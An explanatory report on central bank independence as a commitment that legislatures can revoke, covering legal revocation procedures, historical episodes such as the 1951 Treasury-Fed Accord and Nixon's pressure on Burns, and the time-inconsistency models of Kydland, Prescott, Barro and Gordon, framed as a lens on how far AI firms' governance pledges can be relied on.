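# Central bank independence as a revocable commitment, and what it shows about AI firms' governance pledges

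## What central bank independence is, and who can take it away

A central bank is the public institution that issues a country's money and sets the short-term interest rate that other borrowing costs tend to follow. Central bank independence means that the bank's officials set this rate themselves, without instructions from ministers or a president. Many democracies adopted or strengthened central bank independence in the last decades of the twentieth century. In most of them it rests on an ordinary statute, which the legislature could repeal next year if it had the votes. Legislatures have left these statutes alone for long periods, even when the government disliked the rates the bank set.

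### Interest rates and elections

The Bank of England calls its version of the rate Bank Rate. It pays this rate on money that commercial banks hold with it and charges the same rate on loans it may make to them, so a change soon affects ordinary borrowers and savers. According to the Bank of England's *Interest rates and Bank Rate* (2026), a rise makes mortgages and loans more expensive, which leaves people with less to spend on other things, and it also increases the return on saving. Shops then face weaker demand and find it harder to put up prices, so inflation (the pace at which prices in general rise) slows. A cut has the opposite effect.

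On 5 November 2026 the Bank announced a quarter-point increase in Bank Rate, to 4 percent. Inflation was 3.5 percent against a target of 2, and the Bank expected it to reach about 5 percent by mid-2027 because conflict in the Middle East had pushed up energy prices. Anyone in Britain whose loan follows Bank Rate pays more interest almost immediately. In return, prices will rise less in 2027 than they otherwise would have, but nobody will be able to see the difference.

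The benefits of an interest rate cut come before the harm, so a government facing an election may want one. Bernanke (2010), in *Central Bank Independence, Transparency, and Accountability*, a speech he gave as chairman of the Federal Reserve (the US central bank), argued that a central bank under short-term political influence may face pressure to push output and employment above what the economy can sustain. The gains help in a campaign but then disappear, while the inflation remains. The best-known American case is Richard Nixon's effort to get the Fed chairman Arthur Burns to stimulate the economy before the 1972 election. According to PBS's *Why the Federal Reserve must remain above political influence*, monetary policy was loose before the vote and turned sharply afterwards. A government that controls the central bank can also have it create money to cover the deficit. Bernanke quotes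 the economist David Ricardo, who warned nearly two centuries earlier that ministers with the power to issue paper money would abuse it.

Suppose unions and employers expect prices to rise by 2 percent over the coming year and set wages accordingly. The central bank then cuts rates, spending jumps, and prices rise by 5 percent. Labour is cheap in real terms that year, so firms hire more of it. At the next wage round, pay claims rise to match the higher inflation. Employment drifts back to where it began, but inflation stays at 5 percent. Goodhart (1993), in *Central Bank Independence*, credits this reasoning to Milton Friedman and also concludes that if a government keeps trying to hold unemployment below its sustainable level, inflation will rise without limit.

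If people see the cut coming, they build the higher inflation into their wages and prices in advance, and even the first year's hiring disappears. Inflation bias is economists' term for the extra inflation that arises because the public expects policymakers to give in to the temptation to surprise them. Economists call the underlying problem time inconsistency, and they put it into formal models between 1977 and 1985. It arises when a plan that is best for its maker at the time of the announcement is no longer best when the time comes to carry it out.

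Much therefore depends on credibility, the degree to which other people expect someone to keep a commitment and act on that expectation. In his 2017 speech *Central Bank Independence in Retrospect*, Debelle, then deputy governor of Australia's central bank, uses Britain between mid-2010 and mid-2012 as a test. Inflation ran above target for those two years, but wage growth stayed subdued because people still expected inflation to come back down. Debelle thinks it highly likely that in earlier decades their expectations would have risen with inflation. He concedes that he cannot tell how much of the subdued wage growth was due to the central bank's independence and how much to Britain's published inflation target.

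Goodhart presents the theoretical case for independence with some sympathy, but he calls the idea that governments routinely stimulate the economy before elections "largely mythical". He recalls that in 1981 and 1982 the Bank of England might have run a looser policy than ministers chose if it had been free to decide. Debelle, writing a generation later, found that pre-election booms had ceased for the time being in rich countries but were still a live issue in a number of emerging ones. The temptation is probably weaker than the textbook account suggests. But the credibility argument requires only that wage bargainers suspect ministers might give in to it, even if they rarely do.

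### Freedom to do what, and on whose word

In 1994 Debelle and Stanley Fischer divided independence into two types, and most later writing has kept the division. Goal independence is the freedom to choose what policy aims at, while instrument independence is the freedom to set interest rates in pursuit of a goal that the government may have chosen. They wanted central banks to have only instrument independence, because elected politicians should choose the goals of policy and can then hold the bank to account for reaching them.

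British law follows this division almost exactly. Section 11 of the *Bank of England Act 1998* makes price stability the Bank's first objective in monetary policy, and section 12 requires the Treasury, the finance ministry, to specify at least once a year what price stability means. In New Zealand, the minister issues a "remit" with operational objectives, and a committee of the central bank decides how to meet them. The division is less clear elsewhere. Congress gave the Federal Reserve the goals of maximum employment, stable prices and moderate long-term interest rates, without numerical targets. The *Consolidated version of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union* likewise makes price stability the primary objective in the euro area without defining it. The Federal Reserve and the European Central Bank each chose a 2 percent inflation target themselves, so both also have some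 goal independence.

All four arrangements are examples of delegation, which means handing a decision to a separate body rather than promising to make it in a certain way. Governments tried promises first. Goodhart recounts that in the 1970s and early 1980s they announced targets for money supply growth and promised to stick to them. The statistical link between money and inflation then broke down in almost every country, and the targets were no longer useful. Setting interest rates again required judgment, and the case for delegation was that someone more patient than a minister should exercise it.

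Legal independence is the protection from political control that a statute, treaty or constitution gives a central bank. Actual independence is the bank's freedom from political control in practice, which can be greater or less than the law provides. *The Myth of Central Bank Independence*, a sceptical summary from the Mercatus Center at George Mason University, argues that the Federal Reserve is less free than its statute suggests, while the Bank of Japan before 1998 was far freer than its statute suggested. In Britain, the change in practice came before the change in law. The government announced the Bank of England's independence on 6 May 1997, and according to the Bank's account of the legislation, the new committee was already setting rates under the new procedure before the legislation came into force in 1998.

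The Mercatus summary also argues that legal independence predicts little about inflation. Bernanke and an economist interviewed in Tufts Now's *As the president tries to take control of the nation’s central bank* (2025) read the statistical studies as support for it. Whoever is right, the distinction between legal and actual independence matters for revocation, because a government can undermine a bank's independence through appointments and pressure without changing the statute.

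### Who can revoke it

Central bank independence has fairly concrete protections on paper. For the United States, Wilcox (2026), in *Do Federal Reserve Bank Presidents Have For Cause Protection*, lists the traditional ones as long, overlapping terms for the Fed's governors, funding outside Congress's annual budget process, and for-cause removal, which lets the president dismiss a governor only for a substantial reason. Section 10 of the Federal Reserve Act provides for seven governors with fourteen-year terms, staggered so that no more than one expires in any two-year period. A president who serves four years can therefore expect to fill about two of the seven seats, or more if governors leave early.

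Removing such protections requires changing the law or treaty that contains them. The Fed's are in the Federal Reserve Act, which ends with *Section 31. Reservation of right to amend*. The Bank of England's are in the Bank of England Act 1998, and those of New Zealand's central bank are in the *Reserve Bank of New Zealand Act 2021*. The European Central Bank (ECB), which sets rates for the euro area, gets its independence from the EU treaties, and Article 48 of the *Consolidated version of the Treaty on European Union* sets out how to amend them.

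| Central bank | Who can revoke its independence | Procedure |
|---|---|---|
| Federal Reserve | US Congress | An Act that both houses pass and the president signs, or that two thirds of each house pass over a veto |
| Bank of England | UK Parliament | An ordinary Act of Parliament |
| Reserve Bank of New Zealand | New Zealand Parliament | An ordinary Act of its single chamber |
| European Central Bank | All EU member states together | A treaty change that every member state ratifies or approves |

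The American law is the most explicit. In Section 31 of the Federal Reserve Act, unamended since 1913, Congress reserves the right to "amend, alter, or repeal" the Act. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Cook and For-Cause Removal of Federal Reserve Governors* (2026) points out that Congress could give the president more control just by deleting the governors' for-cause protection, which the Supreme Court upheld in June 2026.

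Britain could end its central bank's independence with an even shorter law. Since 1946 the Treasury has had a general power to give the Bank of England directions, and section 10 of the 1998 Act added six words to that power, "except in relation to monetary policy". An Act removing those words would let ministers direct interest rates again. Under section 12 of its statute, New Zealand's central bank exists until an Act dissolves it. Parliament there has shown that it can move fast on lesser matters. In December 2023 it removed employment from the bank's economic objective, leaving only price stability. Both countries also have override clauses, which let the government overrule the bank openly, by a set procedure and for a limited time.

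The euro area is different in kind because the ECB's independence is protected by a treaty that any EU member state can refuse to change. Article 130 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union bars the ECB from taking instructions from any government, and Article 7 of the ECB's Statute repeats the protection. The treaty lists the articles of the Statute that EU lawmakers can change by ordinary legislation, and Article 7 is not among them. Article 48 of the Treaty on European Union has a simplified procedure for revising the chapters on internal policies, including monetary policy, but it too requires a unanimous vote of the heads of government and then approval in each country. EUR-Lex's official summary, *Revision of EU treaties*, confirms that no route avoids unanimity. Even Poland and Sweden, which do not use the euro, could each block the change alone. Goodhart remarked in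 1993 that treaties can be undone as statutes can and that "it just takes rather longer". This is legally correct but understates the obstacle, because a majority cannot overcome a member state's refusal by waiting.

### Why repeal is a puzzle

While the statute governing the president's dealings with the Fed's governors stands, a US president who breaks it faces a court. The legislature that wrote the statute can change it first and then do as it likes. The UK Parliament's *Parliament's authority* states the British doctrine that no Parliament can pass laws that a future one cannot change. Writing special protection against repeal into the Act would not help, because a later Parliament could overturn that protection too, as the Institute for Government's *Constitutional entrenchment* (2023) explains. In Britain and New Zealand, the ministers who would benefit from lower interest rates usually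 lead the majority that could vote for repeal.

Lawyers have long argued that politics restrains Parliament where the law does not. Public Law for Everyone's *1,000 words / Parliamentary sovereignty* (2014) recalls the Victorian example of an Act ordering the death of all blue-eyed babies, which would be legally valid but which politics keeps off the statute book. Politics would surely prevent such an Act, but it is a less certain restraint on interference with interest rates, because wanting lower rates is ordinary and often popular.

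Goodhart doubted that an independent bank could stray far from what an elected government would have done, since both have to satisfy the public in the end, and a bank that failed to do so would lose its independence. On this view, repeal is rare partly because central bankers take care not to provoke it. He also noted that repeal can do damage before it happens, because wage bargainers and lenders have reason to discount the bank's promises as soon as a party likely to win the next election campaigns on ending the bank's independence.

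Still, governments have openly resented their central banks' interest rates and left the law unchanged, so something seems to hold them back. This report uses "revocation cost" to mean everything a government or firm loses, in time, votes, money and trust, by overriding or repealing its own commitment. The literature offers four main possible explanations for governments' restraint.

- The friction of lawmaking. Repeal takes time and needs the consent of every veto player, meaning each person or body whose agreement a change in the law requires.
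- Convention, an unwritten rule that officials follow because they expect others to follow it and to object to a breach.
- Reputation. A government that goes back on this commitment may find that people believe its other commitments less.
- Political or financial penalty, from voters at the next election or from investors who demand higher interest on the government's debt.

The same question now comes up about companies that develop advanced AI, which have made public pledges about how they will govern themselves and limit the dangers of their systems. The companies can rewrite or withdraw many of these pledges themselves, so anyone deciding how far to rely on them has to ask what, apart from a company's word, would deter it from doing so.

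## Independence before the theory, 1781–1979

In a 1962 essay, Milton Friedman wrote that central banks had "exercised their independence only so long as there has been no real conflict" with the government. In wartime, the treasury wants low interest rates and the bank wants to protect the currency, and in his view the bank almost always gives way. Wachtel (2019), who cites the essay in *Central Bank Independence: More Myth than Reality*, found no earlier discussion of the idea. Friedman did not regret that central banks gave way, because he thought it intolerable for a democracy to hand so much power to people outside political control. He wanted legislators to fix a rule for how fast the money supply could grow. His claim that independence gives way under pressure can be checked against the nearly two centuries of cases that came before economists had a formal theory of independence.

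### Charters with an end date

During the Revolutionary War the Continental Congress paid its bills by printing money until the currency was almost worthless. In 1781 it created the Bank of North America to issue sounder money. The government owned part of the bank at first, but the directors answered only to private stockholders. The Supreme Court's *Trump v. Cook* (2026), the decision that left a Federal Reserve governor in office while her lawsuit continued, opens with this history. According to the Court, Congress had realised it would have to tie its own hands. But the commitment did not last long. The bank accepted state charters in 1782, and its national charter lapsed with the Articles of Confederation in 1789.

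Alexander Hamilton, the first Treasury secretary, made the case for a successor in a report of December 1790. A bank depends on trust, and he thought nobody would fully trust one that the government ran, because a government in difficulty would give in to "the temptations of momentary exigencies". Even if ministers behaved well, he argued, people would suspect them of meddling, and that suspicion would steadily weaken the bank's credit. It would do most harm in an emergency, when the country most needed the bank to be sound. His remedy was to put the bank under private directors whom the government could not instruct. This is most of the modern credibility argument, but Hamilton was thinking about the bank's own credit, not wage bargaining.

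In 1791 Congress chartered the country's first real central bank, the First Bank of the United States, on these lines for twenty years. James Madison led the opposition in the House of Representatives. By 1811 he was president, war was approaching, and he now wanted to keep the bank, which he thought almost a necessity. Congress let the charter lapse anyway, after the vice president broke a Senate tie by voting against renewal. Wood (2006), in *Independent Central Banks*, blames financiers who had initially supported the bank but came to resent its competition.

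The War of 1812 left the government in serious financial trouble, and in 1816 Congress chartered the Second Bank. The president appointed only five of its 25 directors. Madison had vetoed an earlier version because it did not oblige the bank to do enough for the war effort. He wrote that the prospect of financial help was the "sole inducement" for granting a charter.

Andrew Jackson vetoed the renewal in July 1832, four years before the charter ran out, and easily won re-election that autumn. The Supreme Court attributes the bank's end to its independence, because Jackson would not tolerate a national bank he could not control. Wood puts more weight on the government's finances. Jackson remarked in his veto message that the government had nearly paid off its debt, so it no longer needed the bank's help. Wood generalizes that central banks become independent when governments stop needing to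 borrow from them. His best example is the Bank of England, which bought extensions of its charter with loans to the government during more than a century of wars. Parliament gave it more freedom only in 1833, after eighteen years of peace. Wood's rule seems right as far as it goes, but Jackson's veto shows the risk that a government with no need to borrow from its central bank will decide to do without one.

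The end date mattered at least as much as anyone's motives. Opponents of a permanent law have to assemble a majority to repeal it, while opponents of an expiring charter only have to block its renewal. A single Senate vote blocked renewal in 1811, and in 1832 Jackson, who could not have repealed the charter by himself, blocked it with a veto. Congress used twenty-year charters again for the regional Reserve Banks when it founded the Federal Reserve in 1913. It made them permanent in 1927, after which the difficulty of passing a law protected the Fed instead of threatening it.

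### The wartime peg and the Accord of 1951

Congress reorganised the Fed in 1935, taking the Treasury secretary off the board and giving the seven governors their present fourteen-year terms. On paper this made the Fed about as independent as it is today, but in 1942 it gave up control of interest rates.

In April 1942, at the Treasury's request, the Fed committed itself to holding the rate on short-term Treasury bills at 3/8 percent, and it also kept long-term bonds from yielding more than 2.5 percent. Romero explains in *The Treasury-Fed Accord* that this meant buying government securities in whatever quantity was needed. A bond's yield rises when its price falls, so the Fed had to buy every bond that holders wanted to sell at the fixed price. It paid with newly created money, so it could no longer decide how much money there was. Marriner Eccles, the Fed's chairman, would have preferred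 to pay for the war with higher taxes, but he and his colleagues concluded that winning came first. They went along without having to be overridden, as Friedman described.

The war ended in 1945 but the peg stayed. Prices rose by 17.6 percent in the year to June 1947 and by 9.5 percent in the year after that. Hetzel and Leach, in *The Fiftieth Anniversary of the Treasury-Fed Accord*, give two reasons why the Fed put up with it. (Ralph Leach had been on the Fed's staff during the dispute.) Few people at the Fed then believed that a central bank could do much about inflation. The Fed also feared that Congress would end its freedom of action, and that possibility was enough to keep it quiet. When directors of the Philadelphia Reserve Bank called for tighter policy in 1947, the Board in Washington answered that the Treasury would go to the president, the president would go to Congress, and Congress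 would in all probability promptly end that freedom.

President Truman wanted the peg partly because he had bought government bonds during the First World War and seen their price fall afterwards. He thought it immoral to let the same happen to the patriotic buyers of the 1940s. After the Korean War began in June 1950, he also expected the government to need to borrow much more.

The Fed started to resist that August, when its policy committee, the Federal Open Market Committee (FOMC), decided to raise short-term rates without the Treasury's consent. John Snyder, the Treasury secretary, reacted by announcing a large issue of new notes at the old rate, assuming the Fed would have to support it. The Fed bought the new notes while selling other short-term securities at lower prices, so the Treasury got its money and market rates rose anyway. The 2.5 percent ceiling on long-term bonds survived.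 By the winter, after China had entered the war, prices were rising at an annual rate of 21 percent.

On 31 January 1951 Truman called the whole FOMC to the White House, which no president had done before. Its members promised him nothing, but the next morning the White House announced that they had pledged to keep government bond prices stable for as long as the emergency lasted. Eccles, still a governor after Truman dropped him as chairman in 1948, gave the newspapers the committee's record of the meeting without asking his colleagues. The Fed then told the Treasury that from 19 February it would no longer maintain the existing situation in the bond market. The Treasury had a lot of debt to refinance and could not easily do so during a public quarrel over what its bonds would be worth.

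With Snyder in hospital for a cataract operation, his assistant secretary William McChesney Martin negotiated a settlement with the Fed's staff. Both sides gave something up:

- The Fed agreed to keep the rate on its loans to banks at 1.75 percent until the end of the year. It also agreed to spend up to $200 million supporting the price of five-year Treasury notes for a short time.
- The Treasury offered holders of its 2.5 percent bonds an exchange into new bonds that paid 2.75 percent but that they could not sell. It thus paid more interest to take bonds off the market, where the Fed might otherwise have had to buy them. Once the exchange was over, it would have to accept whatever long-term rates the market set.

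The joint statement of 4 March 1951 is one sentence long and mentions no interest rate. Martin asked the Fed to keep the limits on its support for the notes out of the written record. Congress passed no law, so the Accord was an understanding between two agencies that either could have abandoned.

Its first test came within weeks, when the Fed spent the entire $200 million in three days and refused the Treasury's request for more. The price of the long-term bonds fell from nearly 101 to about 97. Truman, meanwhile, had forced out the Fed's chairman, Thomas McCabe, and replaced him with Martin, and many people on Wall Street and at the Fed concluded that the Treasury had recaptured the central bank. But Martin sided with his new colleagues. According to Hetzel and Leach, Truman ran into him on a New York street years later, said only "traitor" and walked on.

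Truman would have needed Congress to reverse the Accord, and he was in no position to ask. A scandal over federal lending had already damaged him, and in April he dismissed General Douglas MacArthur, the commander in Korea. The *Chicago Tribune* then called for Truman's impeachment. Inflation fell below 1.5 percent in 1952, so nobody urgently needed to reopen the question. The next president, Dwight Eisenhower, also wanted stable prices. Martin used this calm to reduce the Fed's role in the bond market. By late 1953 the Fed was dealing only in short-term securities, and private dealers were learning to run the market without it. The Treasury soon found that it could sell its debt without a peg.

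Luck played a large part in this. Still, the Fed won a wartime dispute over the government's borrowing costs, the kind of conflict Friedman expected central banks to lose. He could fairly have replied that the Fed had given way for nine years first and that it won against an unusually weak president.

### Nixon and Burns

Richard Nixon blamed tight money for his defeat in the 1960 election and did not mean to let it happen again. When he swore in his old adviser Arthur Burns as Fed chairman in January 1970, he joked that he respected Burns's independence but hoped Burns would independently come to agree with him.

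*Political Pressure on the Fed* (Drechsel, 2026) documents the pressure Nixon then put on Burns, drawing on Nixon's secret recordings and Burns's diary, which became public only in 2008. The two men were in contact 34 times in the second half of 1971. Burns recorded a "stern letter" from the president that predicted disaster unless Burns expanded the money supply. Nixon also started a smear campaign claiming that Burns wanted a higher salary. In February 1972, Nixon heard that Burns felt optimistic about the economy and so might see less need to loosen policy. Nixon responded, "War is going to be declared if he doesn't come around some."

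Burns never admitted, even in his diary, that he changed policy to please Nixon, but the voting record suggests he may have. Between his arrival and the November 1972 election, members of the FOMC cast 22 dissenting votes, 20 of them for tighter policy. From the election until Nixon's resignation there were 17 dissents, 12 of them for easier policy. The economists Christina and David Romer estimate that in the last quarter of 1971 alone, the Fed eased by more than 1.5 percentage points beyond what economic conditions called for. Robert Hetzel, by contrast, argued in 1998 that Burns blamed inflation on such things as union power rather than monetary policy. That account is compatible with political pressure, since a chairman who does not believe that easy money causes inflation has little reason to fight a president who wants it.

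Nixon did not need to remove Burns or amend the Federal Reserve Act, because Burns did not refuse him. The law would have protected Burns if he had refused, but it left that choice to him.

Drechsel also tries to measure how this kind of pressure affects prices. From the daily schedules of every president from Franklin Roosevelt to Barack Obama, he compiled more than 800 contacts with Fed officials, 92 percent of them with the chairman. Nixon accounts for 160 and Bill Clinton for 6. A raw count is weak evidence of pressure, because a president may call the Fed simply to ask about a recession. Drechsel therefore puts the contacts into a statistical model alongside interest rates, prices, output, government spending and the deficit, using quarterly data from 1933 to 2016. The model predicts each series from the previous two years of all six, and he attributes the unpredicted movements to various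 shocks. He counts a shock as political pressure only if it initially raises contacts, lowers interest rates and raises prices, and if it explains more of the jump in contacts in late 1971 than all the other shocks combined.

The model therefore assumes the initial rise in prices and estimates how much further they rise and whether the economy grows. Ten extra contacts in a quarter lower interest rates by about one percentage point and leave prices about 4 percent higher after several years. Drechsel's headline estimate is that half of Nixon's pressure, kept up for six months, raises prices by about 7 percent over a decade. Half of Nixon's 34 contacts is 17, so this figure is the 4 percent effect of ten contacts multiplied by 1.7. He finds no accompanying gain in output.

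The 7 percent is a rough estimate that treats all 17 contacts as pressure. The model's 68 percent probability range for the price effect lies entirely above zero at several points over the following years, but not at all of them. The effect weakens when Drechsel leaves out the years before 1951, when the Fed was less free. Prices roughly doubled between 1971 and 1981, so pressure on this scale explains only a small part of the decade's inflation. But the result holds when he adds Lyndon Johnson's pressure on the Fed in the 1960s as a second episode, so it does not depend on Nixon alone.

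Drechsel also compares rate cuts made under political pressure with ordinary cuts of the same size. After an ordinary cut, prices rise only briefly, output grows, and professional forecasters end up expecting about one percentage point more inflation. After a cut made under pressure, they end up expecting about 4 points more. When Drechsel restricts the model to pressure that newspapers reported, the effect on prices doubles. These estimates are uncertain, but they are consistent with Hamilton's worry in 1790 about what suspicion would do to a bank.

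### Volcker under much the same law

Paul Volcker became chairman in August 1979. Congress had written the Fed's goals into the Act two years earlier but had not changed the governors' terms or the rule on removing them, so Volcker had much the same legal protection as Burns. He let short-term interest rates climb to nearly 20 percent. Debelle and Fischer estimate in *How Independent Should a Central Bank Be* that this reduced output between 1980 and 1984 by a total of about 16 percent of a year's GDP and lowered inflation by almost nine percentage points from about 12 percent.

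Jimmy Carter, who had appointed Volcker, lost the 1980 election during this period. The two had stayed in contact, and Carter's schedule for one Saturday that July shows twenty minutes with Volcker in the Oval Office, but Volcker did not loosen policy enough to get him re-elected.

Friedman had complained in 1962 that an independent central bank depends too much on strong personalities, and Burns and Volcker illustrate his point well. But the two also faced different political conditions. By 1979 voters had lived through years of rising prices, and a president who attacked the Fed for fighting inflation could no longer count on their sympathy. Drechsel cites research by Francesco Bianchi and Cosmin Ilut, who argue that fiscal policy came into line with Volcker's monetary policy only at the end of 1981, under Ronald Reagan. If so, Volcker had some political support for the later part of his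 campaign against inflation, and his success is weaker evidence against Friedman than it first appears.

### The Bundesbank

West Germany's central bank had a longer record of defying its government. In May 1956 its forerunner, the Bank deutscher Länder, raised its main lending rate from 4.5 to 5.5 percent. Chancellor Konrad Adenauer, who faced an election the next year, attacked the decision in a speech to industrialists in Cologne. He said the guillotine would fall on ordinary people and complained that the bank answered to nobody. The increase stood, and his economics minister, Ludwig Erhard, sided with the bank.

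The following year parliament created the Bundesbank and made it independent of instructions from the government. A minister could attend its council meetings and delay a decision by up to two weeks, but could not block it. The bank's independence rested on an ordinary law. The West German constitution required the federal government to have a central bank but did not mention independence, so a simple majority in parliament could have taken it away.

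No chancellor did so, although two of them had reason to regret it. Erhard, by then chancellor himself, lost office in late 1966 during a slowdown that the Bundesbank's tight policy had helped to bring on. Helmut Schmidt lost office in October 1982, also during a recession and while the bank was fighting inflation. The Bundesbank generally prevailed on interest rates, but the government decided on exchange-rate agreements. In 1978 Schmidt sought and got a European system that would oblige the Bundesbank to buy weaker currencies with newly created marks. In return, the government agreed that the bank could stop buying if this put price stability at risk.

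The usual explanation is that Germans remembered losing their savings in the hyperinflation of 1923 and most of them again in the currency reform of 1948, so a chancellor who fought the central bank risked looking like a threat to the mark. This is plausible, and it would make the political penalty for repeal unusually high in Germany. But the effect of these memories is hard to separate from that of the bank's own achievements. Debelle and Fischer argue more generally that a nation's dislike of inflation may produce both low inflation and an independent central bank, in which case the law gets credit that belongs to public opinion.

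Public memory seems to have protected the Bundesbank from politicians better than it persuaded German unions to moderate their pay claims when the bank announced that it would bring inflation down. By Debelle and Fischer's estimates, each percentage point of disinflation in the early 1980s cost Germany 3.6 percent of a year's GDP, about twice the American figure. They conclude that investors believed the Bundesbank but wage bargainers did not, so the bank had to prove its toughness again each time.

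The Bundesbank is an awkward case for Friedman's claim. Adenauer's attack was a real conflict, and the bank did not give way. But no chancellor ever had to ask it to finance a war, so the kind of conflict Friedman had most in mind never arose. Memory of hyperinflation cannot be the general explanation for independence in this period either. González-Páramo's *In Defense of Central Bank Independence against its Enthusiasts* (2024) counts only five central banks with much independence before 1980: those of West Germany, Switzerland, Austria, Denmark and the United States. Of these countries, only Germany and Austria had been through hyperinflation in the 1920s.

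## Why a government might bind itself: the models of 1977–1985

Hamilton expected ministers in difficulty to misuse a bank they controlled, and Nixon's dealings with Burns support his view. But even a competent, honest government that wants only what its citizens want can produce too much inflation. The economists Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott showed why in 1977, and their argument helped win them the 2004 Nobel memorial prize in economics.

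### Dams, patents and inflation

*Rules Rather than Discretion* (Kydland and Prescott, 1977) gives the example of a flood plain where it would be best if nobody built houses. The government announces that it will not pay for dams there. But once houses are built, protecting them is worth the money, and anyone thinking of building can foresee this. So people build, and the army's engineers put up the dams, even though the government meant what it said and its aims never changed.

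Patents pose the same problem. Once an invention exists, society does best to let everyone copy it, but if a government always allowed this, there would soon be few new inventions. Hardly anyone recommends running patent policy that way. Kydland and Prescott complained that economists did recommend running inflation and unemployment policy that way, by choosing whatever looked best in the current situation.

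That advice relied on optimal control theory, a mathematical technique for steering a system whose condition depends only on present and past events. In an economy, people also act on what they expect the government to do later. Once they have built a house or signed a wage contract, a government choosing afresh ignores how their expectations of its choice influenced those decisions. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott's Contribution to Dynamic Macroeconomics* (2004), the background paper for the prize, stresses that this happens even without a conflict of interest between government and citizens, and even if nothing unforeseen occurs.

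### The model in numbers

Kydland and Prescott drew their inflation example as a diagram. Later writers usually give the government a loss to minimise, in which squared terms make large misses count more than proportionally:

L = ½π² + ½λ(y − k)²

Here π is inflation and y is output, measured in percent above or below its normal level. The government wants output to be k percent above normal, and λ is the weight it puts on output relative to inflation. Output rises above normal only when inflation exceeds the rate that people expected when they set wages, πe:

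y = π − πe

A government might want more than normal output for a respectable reason. Robert Barro and David Gordon, who developed the model in the early 1980s, point out that income taxes and unemployment benefits discourage work, so people collectively produce less than they would like. Their 1983 paper *Rules, Discretion and Reputation in a Model of Monetary Policy* adds a second temptation, because surprise inflation also shrinks the real value of government debt. The United States owed about $1 trillion in 1981, so one percentage point of unexpected inflation was worth about $10 billion to the government, compared with the Federal Reserve's total revenue of about $8 billion from creating money that year.

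Wage bargainers move first and settle on πe. The government then chooses inflation, taking πe as given. It stops where the harm from slightly more inflation equals the gain from slightly more output:

π = λ(k + πe) / (1 + λ)

The bargainers know this formula too. Their forecast is right only if they expect exactly the rate that the government will then choose, so π and πe must be equal. Putting π in place of πe and solving gives

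π = λk

This is the inflation bias. Output is back at normal because nobody was surprised. Economists call this case discretion, which Barro and Gordon (1981) define in *A Positive Theory of Monetary Policy in a Natural-Rate Model* as policy that comes with no guarantees about the government's future behaviour.

Suppose the government would like output 4 percent above normal (k = 4) and cares half as much about output as about inflation (λ = 0.5).

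| Case | Expected inflation | Actual inflation | Output | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Discretion | 2 | 2 | 0 | 6 |
| A promise of zero inflation, believed and kept | 0 | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| The same promise, believed and then broken | 0 | 1.33 | +1.33 | 2.67 |
| Zero inflation when people expect 2 percent | 2 | 0 | −2 | 9 |

Keeping the promise still leaves a loss of 4, because output stays 4 percent below what the government wants and monetary policy cannot change that for long. Discretion adds 2 percent inflation, which raises the loss to 6 without raising output. Breaking a promise that people believe gives the lowest loss, so people have reason not to believe it.

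The last row shows why a government cannot do better just by deciding to lower inflation. If wages have already been set for 2 percent inflation and the government delivers zero, labour becomes too expensive, output falls 2 percent below normal and the loss rises to 9. Once people expect 2 percent inflation, delivering it is the government's best choice. The government then keeps inflation at 2 percent to avoid a recession, and no longer to create a boom.

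Kydland and Prescott concluded that policymakers should follow rules, but they did not propose an independent central bank. They stressed that the reason for rules was not that policymakers are "stupid or evil". They wanted the rules to be simple, so that everyone could see a breach, and slow to change except in emergencies. Congress might, for example, legislate a rule for monetary policy that took effect only after two years. By then most people would have had time to renegotiate their wages, leaving policymakers little surprise to exploit. They also thought that a majority of workers might sensibly choose a constitution that stopped them from seizing capitalists' wealth, since people would save and invest more if they felt safe, and wages would rise.

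### When reputation is enough

In this form of the model, the government chooses only once. Real governments face the same wage bargainers every year, so breaking a promise has consequences. Barro and Gordon assume that people believe the government's promise as long as last year's inflation matched their expectations. After a breach, people expect the discretionary rate for one year and then trust the government again.

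In the worked example, a government that breaks its promise gains 1.33 this year, the difference between 4 and 2.67. Next year it loses 2, the difference between 6 and 4. Let β be the weight it gives to next year's losses compared with this year's. It keeps the promise if 2β is at least 1.33, that is, if β is at least two thirds.

The general condition follows in the same way. The gain from a breach is ½λ²k²/(1 + λ), and the cost, seen from today, is β times ½λ²k². The promise therefore holds when

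β ≥ 1 / (1 + λ)

The result does not depend on the government's ambition, k, because a more ambitious government gains more from a surprise but also loses more from distrust, in the same proportion. A government that cares more about output is easier to hold to its promise, because the inflation it would produce if nobody trusted it is much worse.

A weight of two thirds corresponds to discounting the future at 50 percent a year. Very few governments are that impatient about the country's welfare, though they may be about their own. If ministers care only about their time in office and see a 60 percent chance of still being there next year, their weight on the future is at most 0.6 and the promise fails. This is an argument for delegation. Bibow (2001), in *Reflections on the Current Fashion for Central Bank Independence*, is hostile to the whole theory but grants that, from this point of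 view, an independent bank looks ideal if its staff identify with an institution that will outlive them. Goodhart also accepted that politicians usually look less far ahead.

A government too impatient to keep a promise of zero inflation can still keep a less ambitious one, because a higher promised rate leaves less to gain from a surprise. With a weight of 0.5, the lowest rate it can credibly promise is about 0.3 percent, well below the 2 percent under discretion. Barro and Gordon also find that the credible promise is above zero. Because they assume that the benefit from surprise inflation rises in a straight line instead of levelling off, a promise of zero never quite holds with one year of distrust, however patient the government is. They note that this depends on the form of the loss, and the two-thirds threshold likewise depends on the squared loss used here. The threshold would also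 be lower if distrust lasted longer. In the example, a weight of 0.4 would be enough to sustain a promise of zero if one breach destroyed trust forever.

A government's reputation for low inflation is hardest to maintain in wartime. Barro and Gordon expect governments at war to gain more from surprise inflation, because they need revenue, and to care less about later years. This fits Friedman's view that central banks give way in wartime. Their argument also implies that a government benefits from keeping inflation unexpectedly low in quiet times, even at some loss of output, because it can then use surprise inflation when it badly needs to.

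### What reputation requires

Reputation works in this model only if the players never know which round is the last. In a known final year, the government has no trust left to protect, so it breaks its promise, and people expect it to. That leaves it with nothing to protect in the year before either. The same reasoning applies to every earlier year, so the promise is worthless from the start. A chance that the relationship will end at any time does less damage, because it only makes the government somewhat more impatient.

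People also have to be able to see a breach. *Reputational Constraints on Monetary Policy* (Rogoff 1986), a critical survey of these models, discusses Matthew Canzoneri's work on a central bank that has to forecast how much money people will want to hold. If inflation is too high, the forecast may have been wrong or the bank may have cheated, and outsiders cannot check which. Canzoneri's solution is for people to withdraw their trust whenever inflation passes some threshold. This keeps the bank honest, but its honest mistakes still lead to periods of high expected inflation. People withdraw their trust even though they know the bank did not cheat, because it would cheat if they never did so.

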